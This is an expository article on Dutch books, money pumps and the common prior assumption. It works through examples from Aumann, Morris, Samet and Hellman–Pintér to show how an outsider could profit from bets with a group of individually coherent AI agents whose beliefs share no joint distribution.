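# Can bets exploit a group of AI agents when each agent is coherent? Dutch books, money pumps and the lack of a common prior

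## Bets, coherence and common priors

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose an agent money in every possible outcome, even though each bet is acceptable to the agent at the probabilities it states. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who remarked in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. In 1937, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if nobody can make such a book against them, and "incoherent" otherwise.

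The classic argument concerns a single agent. People now often rely on several AI agents at once, some of them built on models that different companies trained separately. Each agent may obey the laws of probability while no single probability distribution fits them all. Can someone sell such a group a set of bets on which it loses money whatever happens? The answer depends on whether such a set of bets exists, whether anyone could find it and get the agents to take it, and whether the loss falls on anyone who should mind. A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

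### A probability as a price

Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 values the ticket at 60 cents. If it buys at that price, it has a 0.6 probability of gaining 40 cents and a 0.4 probability of losing 60 cents, so its expected gain is zero. The agent expects to profit by buying below 60 cents or selling above 60 cents, where selling means taking the money now and owing a dollar if it rains. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, starts from this disposition to buy at any price up to the agent's probability and sell at that price or more. The same reasoning applies to tickets of any size, so an agent with probability *q* values a ticket that pays *S* dollars at *qS* dollars.

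Now suppose the agent prices rain at 0.6 and a dry day at 0.5. An outsider, meaning the party who offers the bets, knows the agent's stated probabilities and sells it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so the agent loses ten cents either way, and the outsider needs no better information about the weather. If the prices had summed to less than a dollar, say 0.5 and 0.4, the outsider would have bought both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collected the dollar.

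With prices of 0.6 and 0.4, no combination of bets guarantees the agent a loss. Suppose the agent buys *x* tickets on rain and *y* on a dry day, with negative numbers for tickets it sells. Its net result is 0.4(*x* − *y*) if it rains and −0.6(*x* − *y*) if it stays dry. These results have opposite signs unless both are zero, so the agent can't lose in both cases.

De Finetti's theorem extends this to any finite number of events. The laws of probability require that no probability is below zero, that a certain event has probability one, and that when two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. If an agent's prices break any of these laws, some set of bets at those prices loses in every outcome, but no finite set does if the prices obey them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the proof of the second claim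 to Lehman and Kemeny, who each found it in 1955. The claim holds because an agent whose prices come from a probability distribution expects to break even on each ticket at its own price, and therefore on any finite collection of tickets. A collection that lost in every outcome would have a negative expectation under every distribution, including the agent's, so no such collection can exist.

Stated probabilities are coherent when at least one probability distribution fits them. This is a weak requirement, since an agent can meet it and still be badly wrong. For example, an agent is coherent if it gives 0.99 to rain in the Atacama desert tomorrow and 0.01 to a dry day.

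A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the trader worse off for certain. Unlike a Dutch book, it exploits preferences and needs no uncertain event. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson gives the example of a job candidate who holds contract A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The candidate pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The sequence matters, unlike in a Dutch book placed all at once, because a candidate who knew the three offers in advance would take C and stop. Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers so that they catch even a trader with foresight. Dutch books can also be spread over time, and these threaten agents that plan to revise their probabilities in the wrong way. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book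 Arguments*, Wlodek Rabinowicz points out that in all these schemes the bookie knows no more than the agent does. This condition matters because losing to someone with better information would show nothing about the agent's reasoning.

### Two agents and one event

The simplest case with two agents needs only one event. The first agent gives it a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.4. They give 0.3 and 0.6 to the event not happening, so each is coherent, and by de Finetti's theorem no outsider can make a Dutch book against either of them alone. But an outsider can trade with both, selling the first agent a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for $0.65 and buying the same ticket from the second for $0.45. Each agent expects to make five cents.

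| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | +0.35 | −0.55 | +0.20 |
| It does not happen | −0.65 | +0.45 | +0.20 |

If the event happens, the second agent pays the outsider a dollar, which the outsider pays to the first agent. If it does not, nobody owes anything further. Either way, the outsider keeps the 20 cents between the two prices. The agents' probabilities differ by 0.30, which amounts to 30 cents on a one-dollar bet, and the outsider left each agent five cents of expected profit. Neither agent faces a sure loss, since each comes out ahead in one of the two outcomes. Together, however, they are certain to lose money, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a fault in anyone.

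### States, information and the common prior

Two coherent agents can assign different probabilities because they have different information, or because they would disagree even with the same information. To separate these causes, economists list the possible states. A state is a complete description of the world, including what each agent has learned. An agent's private information is a partition of the states into non-overlapping cells. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before learning the cell, and its posteriors are those it assigns afterwards. The posterior for an event is the share of the cell's prior probability that lies inside the event. Agents have a common prior when a single distribution over the states yields every agent's posteriors if each agent conditions on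 its own information.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) gives an example with four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and an event that holds in *a* and *d*. Agent 1 learns whether the state is in the pair {*a*, *b*} or the pair {*c*, *d*}. Agent 2 learns only whether the state is *d*. Agent 1's posterior for the event is 1/2 in every state, because the event holds in exactly one state of each pair. Agent 2's posterior is 1 in state *d* and 1/3 in the other states.

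If the true state is *a*, the agents give the event probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3, although they share a prior and have made no errors in reasoning. Each even knows the other's posterior. Agent 1 knows that the state is *a* or *b*, and agent 2's posterior is 1/3 in both. Agent 2 knows that agent 1's posterior is 1/2 in every state. But the posteriors are not common knowledge, which would require that both agents know them, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end. The second condition fails because agent 2 cannot rule out state *c*, in which agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

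By Aumann's agreement theorem, if two agents have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors are equal. Aumann thought the mathematics trivial once the framework was in place, and the proof fits in a few lines. It uses the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between the two agents. Each agent's cells divide this set exactly, but in different ways. If agent 1's posterior is 0.7 in each of its cells, the event has probability 0.7 within the whole set, because an average of equal numbers is that same number. If agent 2's posterior were 0.4 in each of its cells, the same prior would also have to give the event probability 0.4 within that set, which is impossible.

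Another of Aumann's examples shows how such a gap closes. Two people start with the same uniform prior about how a coin is weighted, and each privately watches one toss. One sees heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Before they compare probabilities, an outsider could sell a bet on heads to the first at 0.60 and buy the same bet from the second at 0.40. Once they tell each other their probabilities, both can work out that there was one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but by the theorem they keep exchanging and revising their probabilities until they match.

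All of this depends on the common prior, and people dispute whether reasonable agents must have one. John Harsanyi held that differences in probability should come entirely from differences in information. Aumann saw that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other's opinions keep disagreeing, sometimes strongly. He did not think the evidence conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating their posteriors.

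Nor is the common prior a claim about anyone's past. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, describe two agents and five states. One agent can tell the first three states from the last two, and the other can tell the first two from the last three. If both start from the uniform distribution, they have a common prior. If the first agent starts instead with 1/6 on each of the first three states and 1/4 on each of the last two, its posteriors come out exactly as before: 1/3 each within the group of three, 1/2 each within the pair. Nothing in its betting would change. What matters for betting is whether some common prior *could have* produced the posteriors, whatever the agents in fact began with. (Hellman and Pintér also use "money pump" in a technical sense of their own. In their sense it is a probability distribution, the belief of an uninformed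 party, for which some trade exists that the informed agent never expects to lose on and from which the uninformed party expects to gain.)

### Three ways to lack a shared distribution

Agents can fail to share a distribution by putting different prices on the same event, such as 0.7 and 0.4. This kind of failure is the easiest to see, and an outsider needs only the two prices to act on it. But different prices are poor evidence about priors, because the people in the coin example had different prices and a common prior.

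A deeper failure occurs when no common prior could have produced the agents' posteriors, and detecting it requires comparing posteriors across states. In another example with four states, numbered 1 to 4, agent 1 learns whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, while agent 2 learns whether it is in the pair 2 and 3 or the pair 4 and 1. Within its pairs, agent 1 considers state 1 twice as likely as 2, and 3 twice as likely as 4. Agent 2 considers 2 twice as likely as 3, and 4 twice as likely as 1. Each agent's posteriors are coherent, but a common prior would have to make state 1 twice as likely as 2, four times as likely as 3, eight times as likely as 4, and therefore sixteen times as likely as itself, which is impossible.

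The difference affects how the agents should respond to an outsider. In the numbered example, agent 1 gives the event "state 1 or state 3" a probability of 2/3 whatever it learns, and agent 2 gives it 1/3 whatever it learns. The outsider can make them the same offers in every state, so the offers carry no information. In Aumann's lettered example, an outsider who always sold to the agent with the higher probability would sell to agent 1 in state *c* and buy from it in state *d*. Agent 1 cannot tell *c* from *d* on its own, but it could infer the state from the direction of the offer, see that it would lose money on the trade, and refuse. Economists have proved more generally that, with finitely many states, posteriors lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet from which every agent expects to gain in every state.

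A group of agents can also be exploited when no two of them price the same event, if their questions are linked. Suppose three agents comment on an election with several candidates. One gives Adams a 0.3 chance of winning, another gives Baker 0.3, and the third gives 0.5 to the proposition that one of those two wins. Any two of these numbers are consistent with each other. But only one candidate can win, so any distribution that fits the first two numbers must give the third proposition 0.6. The agents therefore have no joint distribution, meaning a single distribution over all the questions that reproduces every agent's stated probabilities. Suppose each ticket pays a dollar if its proposition is true. The outsider sells the Adams ticket and the Baker ticket for $0.30 each and buys the "Adams or Baker" ticket for $0.50. If either candidate wins, the outsider collects a dollar on the ticket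 it bought and pays a dollar on one it sold. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The outsider keeps ten cents in every case, or seven if it offers each agent a price one cent better. This would be an ordinary Dutch book against an incoherent agent if one agent had stated all three numbers, but here each agent is coherent.

That is also true of the other two failures. Even careful checks of each agent on its own would not reveal any of these failures.

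### What the bets take for granted

Every bet described so far rests on assumptions about how agents behave. The standard assumption is that an agent has a single price at which it will both buy and sell. The two-agent bet requires only that the gap between the agents' probabilities be wider than the margins they insist on. The stakes must be small, so that a dollar won and a dollar lost matter equally to the agent. De Finetti insisted on limiting the stakes, while Ramsey had already noticed that people may ignore very small ones out of a "reluctance to bother with trifles". The agent must also accept each offer that looks fair or favourable at its stated probabilities, without declining out of suspicion or changing its price in response to the offer. Finally, the loss is certain only if the parties place and settle the bets.

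To exploit a single agent, the outsider also needs the Package Principle. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) defines this as the principle that an agent that ought to pay one price for one bet and another price for a second ought to pay the sum for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus. That person might take either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both together, for fear of having to walk home. The outsider doesn't need this principle against the agents at 0.7 and 0.4, because each agent takes only one ticket and only the outsider adds the two together.

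## No common prior means a sure profit for an outsider

The trade with the agents at 0.7 and 0.4 is the simplest case of a general theorem. Suppose there are finitely many states and each agent has posteriors in every state. Then an agreeable bet exists exactly when those posteriors have no common prior. An agreeable bet gives the agents payoffs that never sum to more than zero, yet every agent expects a gain in every state. An outsider who offers such a bet can charge each agent slightly less than it expects to gain. The agents still accept, and the outsider keeps the fees whatever happens.

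Economists knew by 1983 that agents with a common prior who care only about expected money will not bet with one another. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris 2020) traces the history of the converse, that without a common prior there is always a bet. Stephen Morris proved the converse in a 1991 doctoral thesis, thought it straightforward, and put it in the appendix of the published version, *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris 1994). Yossi Feinberg independently proved it in a 1996 thesis, published as *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (Feinberg 2000). Feinberg wanted to describe a common prior using only the agents' current beliefs, at a time when economists were arguing over what such a prior could mean if there had never been an earlier stage. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) then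 gave a short geometric proof. Morris also credits Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle, whose 1990 paper on games implied the equivalence.

### A bet over four states

Hellman and Pintér give an example with two agents and four states. Agent 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and considers the two states in each pair equally likely. Agent 2 learns whether the state is in {1, 4} or {2, 3}. It considers states 1 and 4 equally likely in the first case and is certain of state 2 in the second.

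No common prior could produce these posteriors. Agent 1's posteriors require states 1 and 2 to have equal prior probabilities, and likewise states 3 and 4. Agent 2's require states 1 and 4 to have equal prior probabilities and state 3 to have probability zero. All four probabilities would then be zero, but they have to sum to one.

Hellman and Pintér's agreeable bet pays agent 1 the amounts 2, −1, 4 and −3 in the four states, and agent 2 the opposite amounts. If agent 1 learns that the state is 1 or 2, it expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.50. If it learns that the state is 3 or 4, it expects (4 − 3)/2 = 0.50. When the state is 1 or 4, agent 2 expects (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.50. When the state is 2 or 3, agent 2 is certain that it is 2, so it expects 1. An outsider could arrange the bet and charge each agent 0.40.

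| State | Agent 1 after the fee | Agent 2 after the fee | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.60 | −2.40 | +0.80 |
| 2 | −1.40 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| 3 | +3.60 | −4.40 | +0.80 |
| 4 | −3.40 | +2.60 | +0.80 |

Each agent still expects to gain at least 0.10, whatever it has learned. The outsider could charge anything below 0.50, the smallest gain that either agent expects before the charge.

*Belief consistency and trade consistency* (Lehrer and Samet, 2014) shows that a bet between agents can be converted into a Dutch book against them, and a Dutch book into a bet. Take the single event to which the agents gave probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. The outsider sold a ticket at 65 cents, bought one at 45 cents and kept 20 cents. If it returned ten cents to each agent, they would have a plain bet with each other at 55 cents, from which each expects to gain 15 cents. An outsider who starts from that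 bet and takes half of each agent's expected gain makes 15 cents whether or not the event happens. So whenever coherent agents are willing to bet with each other in every state, an outsider can make a Dutch book against them as a group.

### Why there must be a bet

One half of the theorem, that agents with a common prior have no agreeable bet, has a short proof. Suppose they did have one. Under the common prior, each agent's expected payoff is a weighted average of what it expects in each of its cells. Those expectations are all positive, so the sum of the agents' expected payoffs is positive too. But the payoffs never sum to more than zero in any state, so their expected sum can't be positive.

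For the other half, Samet pictures each distribution over the states as a point. With four states, the points fill a tetrahedron whose corners are the distributions that give one state probability 1. An agent's possible priors are the distributions that yield its posteriors when it conditions on its information. Each prior is an average of the agent's posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of its cells, and any choice of weights gives a possible prior. The possible priors therefore form the convex hull of the posteriors, which is the smallest set that contains them and the straight line between any two of the set's points.

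In Hellman and Pintér's example, each agent has two posteriors, so its possible priors form a line segment. Agent 1's segment runs from (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), and agent 2's from (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0, 0). A common prior would be a point on both segments, but the segments do not meet.

When two such sets have no point in common, a flat plane fits between them without touching either. This means there is a number *g*(*s*) for each state *s*, and a constant *c*, such that the sum of *p*(*s*)*g*(*s*) over the states is above *c* for every possible prior *p* of agent 1 and below *c* for every possible prior of agent 2. If *g*(*s*) is a payoff in dollars, that sum is the expected payoff. Subtracting *c* from the payoff in every state therefore makes the expected payoff positive under all of agent 1's posteriors and negative under all of agent 2's. A bet that pays these new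 amounts to agent 1 and their negatives to agent 2 is agreeable. The payoffs 2, −1, 4 and −3 describe one plane that passes between the two segments.

Larger groups need another step, because each pair of agents may have a common prior while the whole group has none. Suppose there are three states. Agent A learns only whether the state is 1, agent B only whether it is 2, and agent C only whether it is 3. When the answer is no, A considers 2 twice as likely as 3, B considers 3 twice as likely as 1, and C considers 1 twice as likely as 2. A and B have the common prior (1/7, 4/7, 2/7), and the other two pairs have similar ones. But a common prior for all three agents would have to satisfy all three ratios at once, which is impossible because together they make state 1 eight times as likely as itself.

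Samet handles such groups by combining one distribution per agent into a single list. One set contains every list in which each agent's entry is one of its own possible priors, and another contains every list in which all the entries are the same distribution. A common prior is a list that belongs to both sets. If there is none, a plane again separates the sets, and its coefficients give payoffs for each agent. The agents' expected payoffs then sum to more than zero, although the actual payoffs sum to less than zero in every state. Samet raises the payoffs until they sum to exactly zero in every state. Some agent might still expect a loss while the others expect larger gains, so fixed payments among the agents spread the gains until everyone expects to profit.

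One agreeable bet for A, B and C pays A the amounts 1, 3 and −4 in states 1, 2 and 3. It pays B −4, 1 and 3, and it pays C 3, −4 and 1. Each agent expects to gain 1 when the answer to its question is yes and 2/3 when it is no. An outsider who charges each agent 0.60 keeps 1.80 in every state.

### Searching for the bet

The theorem guarantees that a bet exists, and a standard method of optimisation, linear programming, can find it. Let *x*ᵢ(*s*) be the payoff to agent *i* in state *s*, and let *q*ᵢ(*s*) be the probability that agent *i* gives to *s* once it has learned the cell that contains *s*. The task is to make a number *ε* as large as possible under three conditions:

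- in every state *s*, the payoffs *x*ᵢ(*s*) sum to at most zero over the agents;
- for every agent *i* and each of its cells, the sum of *q*ᵢ(*s*)*x*ᵢ(*s*) over the cell is at least *ε*;
- *ε* is at most 1.

The program caps *ε* at 1 because doubling the stakes doubles every expected gain. If an agreeable bet exists, scaling it up brings *ε* to 1. If none exists, the maximum *ε* is zero, which the agents get by not betting.

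Every linear program has a dual, which is the problem of finding non-negative weights on the original program's conditions. Here the weights are *φ*(*s*) on the condition for state *s* and *λ*ᵢ(*C*) on the condition for agent *i* and cell *C*. They must satisfy *φ*(*s*) = *λ*ᵢ(*C*)*q*ᵢ(*s*) for every agent *i*, cell *C* and state *s* in that cell. Once the weights are scaled so that the *φ*(*s*) sum to one, this is the definition of a common prior: *φ* is the prior and *λ*ᵢ(*C*) is the probability it gives to the cell. Morris proves the theorem this way, using Farkas' lemma, the result about linear inequalities that underlies duality. The search therefore produces either a bet or a common prior, and either can be checked by simple arithmetic.

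For Hellman and Pintér's example, the program has only eight payoffs to find. Realistic cases are much larger, since twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions already give more than a million states, before counting what each agent might have learned. The outsider also needs to know each agent's posteriors in states that did not occur, whereas against the agents at 0.7 and 0.4 it needed only those two numbers. It could hardly get this information from human traders, but if it had copies of AI agents, it could in principle run each copy on every input the agent might receive and record the answers.

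Settling the bet can also be difficult, since its payoffs may depend on what the agents learned as well as on the outside world. Morris considers a more practical kind of bet, in which each agent's payoff depends only on an outside fact and that agent's own information. This restriction leaves fewer bets, so the agents can avoid exploitation under a weaker condition than a common prior. If agents also keep their information private, a bet must give them a reason to report it honestly, and even fewer differences in belief lead to trade.

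### How common the gap is, and how large

In *How Common Are Common Priors?*, Hellman and Samet hold the agents' information fixed and vary their posteriors. Two states are linked if some agent cannot tell them apart, and we assume that these links connect all the states, directly or indirectly. If splitting any agent's cell (a set of states that the agent cannot tell apart) would disconnect the states, then every possible set of posteriors has a common prior. Otherwise, the sets of posteriors with a common prior are "nowhere dense", which means that close to any set of posteriors there is a whole region of others without a common prior.

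Loops among the states explain the difference. Suppose agent 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2 or state 3 from state 4, while agent 2 cannot tell state 2 from state 3. The states form a chain, and each posterior fixes the ratio between the prior probabilities of two neighbouring states. A common prior can satisfy these ratios one after another. If agent 2 also cannot tell state 4 from state 1, the chain closes into a loop, and a common prior requires the ratios around it to multiply to one. Training two models separately would not enforce that equality, although similar training data might bring them close to it.

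A group's losses are limited if it is close to having a common prior. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a "prior distance" that measures how far a group is from having one. If the distance is *δ* and no payoff in a bet exceeds *M*, it cannot be common knowledge that every agent expects to gain *δM*. At a distance of 0.01, an outsider who offers bets with payoffs of up to $100 cannot charge every agent a dollar in every state. More information can only reduce the distance. So even if separately built agents typically lack an exact common prior, exploiting this may earn very little after trading costs.

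### One distribution for a whole team

Suppose an orchestrator, a program that assigns work to a team of agents and answers for the results, adopts a single distribution to evaluate the team's work. Hellman and Pintér's results on a "multiplayer money pump" then apply. Like their money pump for a single agent, it is a distribution *p* over the states rather than a cycle of trades. Someone can offer the agents bets on which no agent expects a loss in any state, while the sum of the agents' payoffs has a negative expected value under *p*. An orchestrator that holds *p* would expect to lose, because it bears the agents' combined result.

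Hellman and Pintér prove that three statements are equivalent: the agents have no common prior, there is an agreeable bet, and every distribution over the states is a multiplayer money pump. In the four-state example, the bet produces the pump because the two agents' payoffs after fees sum to −0.80 in every state, so their expected sum is −0.80 under any distribution the orchestrator could adopt. Averaging the agents' probabilities or choosing the best-informed agent's would not prevent this loss as long as the agents keep betting at their own posteriors.

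Even when the agents have a common prior, the orchestrator can choose a distribution *p* that is not one. Any such *p* lies outside at least one agent's set of possible priors. A plane separates *p* from that set, which gives a bet that this agent never expects to lose money on but that loses money on average under *p*. The other agents need not bet. Suppose the orchestrator of the four-state team considers all the states equally likely. Agent 2 gives state 3 zero probability whatever it learns, so it would agree to pay a dollar in state 3 in return for ten cents in state 2. Under the orchestrator's distribution, this bet loses 22.5 cents on average. It is not a Dutch book, because the agent gains money in state 2 and breaks even in states 1 and 4. An outsider can make the team lose in every state only if the agents have no common prior.

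### Bets that pay only in some states

A common prior gives only limited protection, because it can assign zero probability to the states in which the agents disagree. In another of Hellman and Pintér's examples, both agents learn whether the state is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. If it is 1 or 2, both consider the two states equally likely. If it is 3 or 4, agent 1 considers them equally likely, but agent 2 is certain of state 3. The agents have a common prior, (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), which assigns zero probability to states 3 and 4. They have no agreeable bet, because they agree about everything in states 1 and 2.

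Yet there is a bet that pays agent 1 nothing in states 1 and 2, −1 in state 3 and 2 in state 4, and pays agent 2 the opposite amounts. When the state is 3 or 4, agent 1 expects to gain 0.50 and agent 2 expects to gain 1. Hellman and Pintér call such a bet "weakly agreeable" because in at least one state the agents are all certain that everyone expects to gain, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. An outsider who charges each agent 0.40 in states 3 and 4 makes 0.80 there and nothing elsewhere, so the outsider cannot lose but is not sure to profit. Ruling out such bets requires a common prior that gives positive probability to every self-contained set of states, meaning every set that all the agents are certain of whenever the true state is in it.

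An "acceptable" bet requires even less. No agent expects a loss in any state, and at least one agent expects a gain in at least one state. For example, suppose Bob assigns zero probability to two states, whatever he learns, while Anne knows that the true state is one of the two whenever it is. Bob expects no loss from agreeing to pay Anne a dollar in those states, and Anne expects to gain the dollar when one of them is the true state. Agents have no acceptable bet exactly when they have a common prior that gives positive probability to everything any of them might learn. Morris proved this version. It is the least reliable for an outsider, because an agent that expects to break even has no positive reason to trade.

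### Agents that are certain of falsehoods

Economists usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Hellman (2013), in *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree*, drops this assumption and lets an agent give the true state zero probability, as agent 2 does in state 3 of the four-state example. Two agents can then start from the same distribution and still end up without a common prior. Suppose both consider three states equally likely. Agent 1 learns nothing. Agent 2 misreads its evidence, rules out state 1 whatever the true state is, and gives states 2 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each. Agent 1 then gives the event "state 1 or state 2" a probability of 2/3, agent 2 gives it 1/2, and both numbers are public. An outsider can sell a ticket on the event to agent 1 for 65 cents, buy one from agent 2 for 52 cents, and keep 13 cents in every state.

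Hellman calls the shared starting point a "delusional" common prior and finds a condition under which it prevents agreeable bets. The condition concerns a chain that starts with the states at least one agent considers possible, continues with the states at least one agent would consider possible in those, and so on. This chain must eventually lead to a set of states within which all the agents consider the same states possible. In the three-state example it never does, because agent 1 always considers state 1 possible and agent 2 never does.

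One agent's mistake can also spread. In another of Hellman's examples, Anne and Bob trade shares in a company. Bob relies on a faulty device that misreports which signal he has received, so he overestimates the chance of good news and buys. Anne, who has reasoned correctly, sells. She then takes Bob's purchase as evidence, wrongly concludes that the news is good, and starts buying too. By the third day both want as many shares as they can get. They now agree, so an outsider can't profit from a disagreement between them, but both are wrong. Someone who knew the truth could take money from both, but that would be trading on better information, not a Dutch book.

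### Infinitely many states

Having a common prior is equivalent to having no agreeable bet when there are finitely many states, or when technical conditions make an infinite set behave similarly. With infinitely many states, a common prior still rules out agreeable bets if the payoffs are bounded, but Feinberg gave an example in which the agents have neither a common prior nor an agreeable bet. Lehrer and Samet found that posteriors can lack a common prior even though, for any positive margin, some distribution is within that margin of every agent's possible priors. In such a case, no bet gives every agent at least a fixed positive expected gain in every state, so if an outsider charged a flat fee, some agent would refuse the bet in some state.

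*Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2026) gives two examples that share a single common prior, but only one allows a bet that both sides would accept. In both examples, the states form infinitely many rows, each numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Anne can identify state 0 in each row but confuses 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. Ben confuses 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. In the example that allows the bet, both consider the two states in every pair equally likely. Ben can then agree to pay Anne a dollar in the even-numbered states of one row and collect a dollar from her in the odd-numbered ones. Anne gains a dollar in state 0 and expects to break even in every other state, while Ben expects to break even in all of them. Because the row is infinite, it has no last state where one of them would expect to lose.

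In the other example, Anne considers the lower-numbered state twice as likely in certain pairs, which become rarer further along the row. To keep both agents willing to bet, the payoffs would have to double at each of these pairs and so grow without limit. The definition of a bet forbids this, so no acceptable bet exists. Yet both examples have the same single common prior, which gives every individual state a probability of zero. The priors the agents share therefore can't show whether someone can exploit them. Hellman and Pintér prove that exploitability depends on how the agents' sets of possible priors lie in relation to one another, and they suggest speaking of "consistency of beliefs" instead of a common prior. Any actual team of programs can distinguish only finitely many situations, so the finite theorem applies to it.

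### Testing a record of forecasts

An observer rarely knows two agents' posteriors in every state, but may have a record of the probabilities they gave on many yes-or-no questions. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) ask which patterns of forecasts could come from agents with a common prior. For two agents, a quantitative version of Aumann's agreement theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which Philip Dawid and colleagues had found in 1995.

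It applies to any set *A* of forecasts by agent 1 and any set *B* of forecasts by agent 2. Across all questions, the sum of agent 1's forecasts that fell in *A*, minus the sum of agent 2's forecasts that fell in *B*, must not exceed the number of questions on which agent 1's forecast was in *A* and agent 2's was outside *B*. The same must hold with the agents' roles reversed.

The condition limits what an outsider can earn. Suppose the outsider sells agent 1 a one-dollar ticket at its stated probability whenever the forecast falls in *A*, and buys one from agent 2 at its stated probability whenever its forecast falls in *B*. The outsider takes in the difference between the two sums. If it trades with both agents, the tickets cancel. If it trades only with agent 1, it may owe up to a dollar, and if it trades only with agent 2, it holds a ticket and owes nothing. When the condition fails, the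 outsider's income exceeds the most it could owe. Two agents who always said 0.7 and 0.4 would fail the condition, because the outsider would take in 30 cents on each question and owe nothing.

Suppose each agent assigns every question a probability of either 90% or 10%. If the agents have a common prior, each is on the wrong side of a question 10% of the time on average. Any two agents can differ only when one of them is wrong, which happens at most 20% of the time. Their forecasts must therefore match on at least 80% of questions. More generally, if agents always say *r* or 1 − *r*, with *r* above one half, any two must match at least 2*r* − 1 of the time.

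Suppose the 90% and 10% forecasters match on only 60 of 100 questions. On each question, the outsider sells agent 1 a ticket on the answer it favours for 90 cents, and buys from agent 2 a ticket on the answer it thinks unlikely for 10 cents. When the agents favour different answers, both tickets are on the same answer and the outsider keeps 80 cents. When they favour the same answer, the outsider loses 20 cents if they are right and gains $1.80 if they are wrong. Over the 100 questions it makes at least 40 × $0.80 − 60 × $0.20, or $20. The offer made to each agent depends only on that agent's own forecast, so it reveals nothing about the other's. But the outsider must know in advance how often the agents will match. In a short record, two agents with a common prior could match on fewer than 80% of questions by chance.

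With three or more agents, every pair can fit a common prior even though the whole group cannot. Suppose each agent says 75% or 25%, and the forecasts follow four equally frequent patterns. In one pattern all three agents say 25%, and in each of the others a different agent says 25% while the other two say 75%. Each pair gives the same forecast half the time, which is exactly the minimum a common prior allows. At that minimum, the answer must be yes whenever two agents both say 75%, which happens on three quarters of the questions. But each agent's forecasts average only 50%, so no common prior can fit all three. On every question, the outsider sells one ticket at 75 cents to each agent who says 75% and buys two tickets at 25 cents each from each agent who says 25%. It makes $1 on each mixed pattern, where the tickets cancel, and loses at most $1.50 when all three agents say 25%. Over four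 questions, one of each pattern, it is certain to make at least $1.50.

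## Forecasts that agree wherever they overlap but fit no joint distribution

A group's forecasts on a single occasion can also fail to fit any joint distribution, even when no two agents disagree about any question they both answer. This can happen when each agent forecasts only part of a problem and the parts overlap.

Suppose that judges X, Y and Z will each vote yes or no on a case. Agent 1 forecasts the votes of X and Y, agent 2 those of Y and Z, and agent 3 those of X and Z. Each agent gives each of its judges a probability of 1/2 of voting yes, and gives its two judges a probability of 0.9 of voting differently. *Multivariate distributions with fixed marginals and correlations* (2013) shows that these numbers determine each agent's full table of probabilities. Agent 1 gives 0.45 to "X yes, Y no", 0.45 to "X no, Y yes", and 0.05 to each of the two outcomes in which the votes match. The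 other agents' tables contain the same numbers. The entries in each table are positive and sum to one, so every agent is coherent. Any two agents share one judge, and they agree on the probability that this judge votes yes.

An outsider sells each agent a ticket that pays a dollar if the agent's two judges vote differently. At the agents' own probabilities, the three tickets cost $2.70 in total. Each judge can vote only two ways, so at least two of the three must vote the same way, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. The outsider therefore never owes more than $2.

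| Outcome | Pairs that differ | Outsider pays | Outsider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three votes match | 0 | $0 | $2.70 |
| One judge votes against the other two | 2 | $2.00 | $0.70 |

If the outsider charged only 80 cents a ticket, each agent would expect to gain 10 cents, and the outsider would still keep at least 40 cents.

### Why checking two agents at a time finds nothing

The forecasts of any two of these agents fit a single joint distribution. For agents 1 and 2, suppose a fair coin decides Y's vote, and X and Z each vote differently from Y with probability 0.9, independently of each other. This distribution over all three votes reproduces both agents' tables. The same construction works for the other two pairs. An outsider who could trade with only two of the agents therefore couldn't make a Dutch book, and an auditor who compared the agents two at a time would find no inconsistency.

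The conflict appears only when agent 3 is added. Agent 3 gives a probability of 0.9 that X and Z vote differently. Under the distribution just described, that probability is only 0.18, and no distribution that fits agents 1 and 2 puts it above 0.2. This is because X and Z can differ only if one of them votes with Y. Agents 1 and 2 each forecast one of these two matches and give it a probability of 0.1, so the probability that either occurs is at most 0.2.

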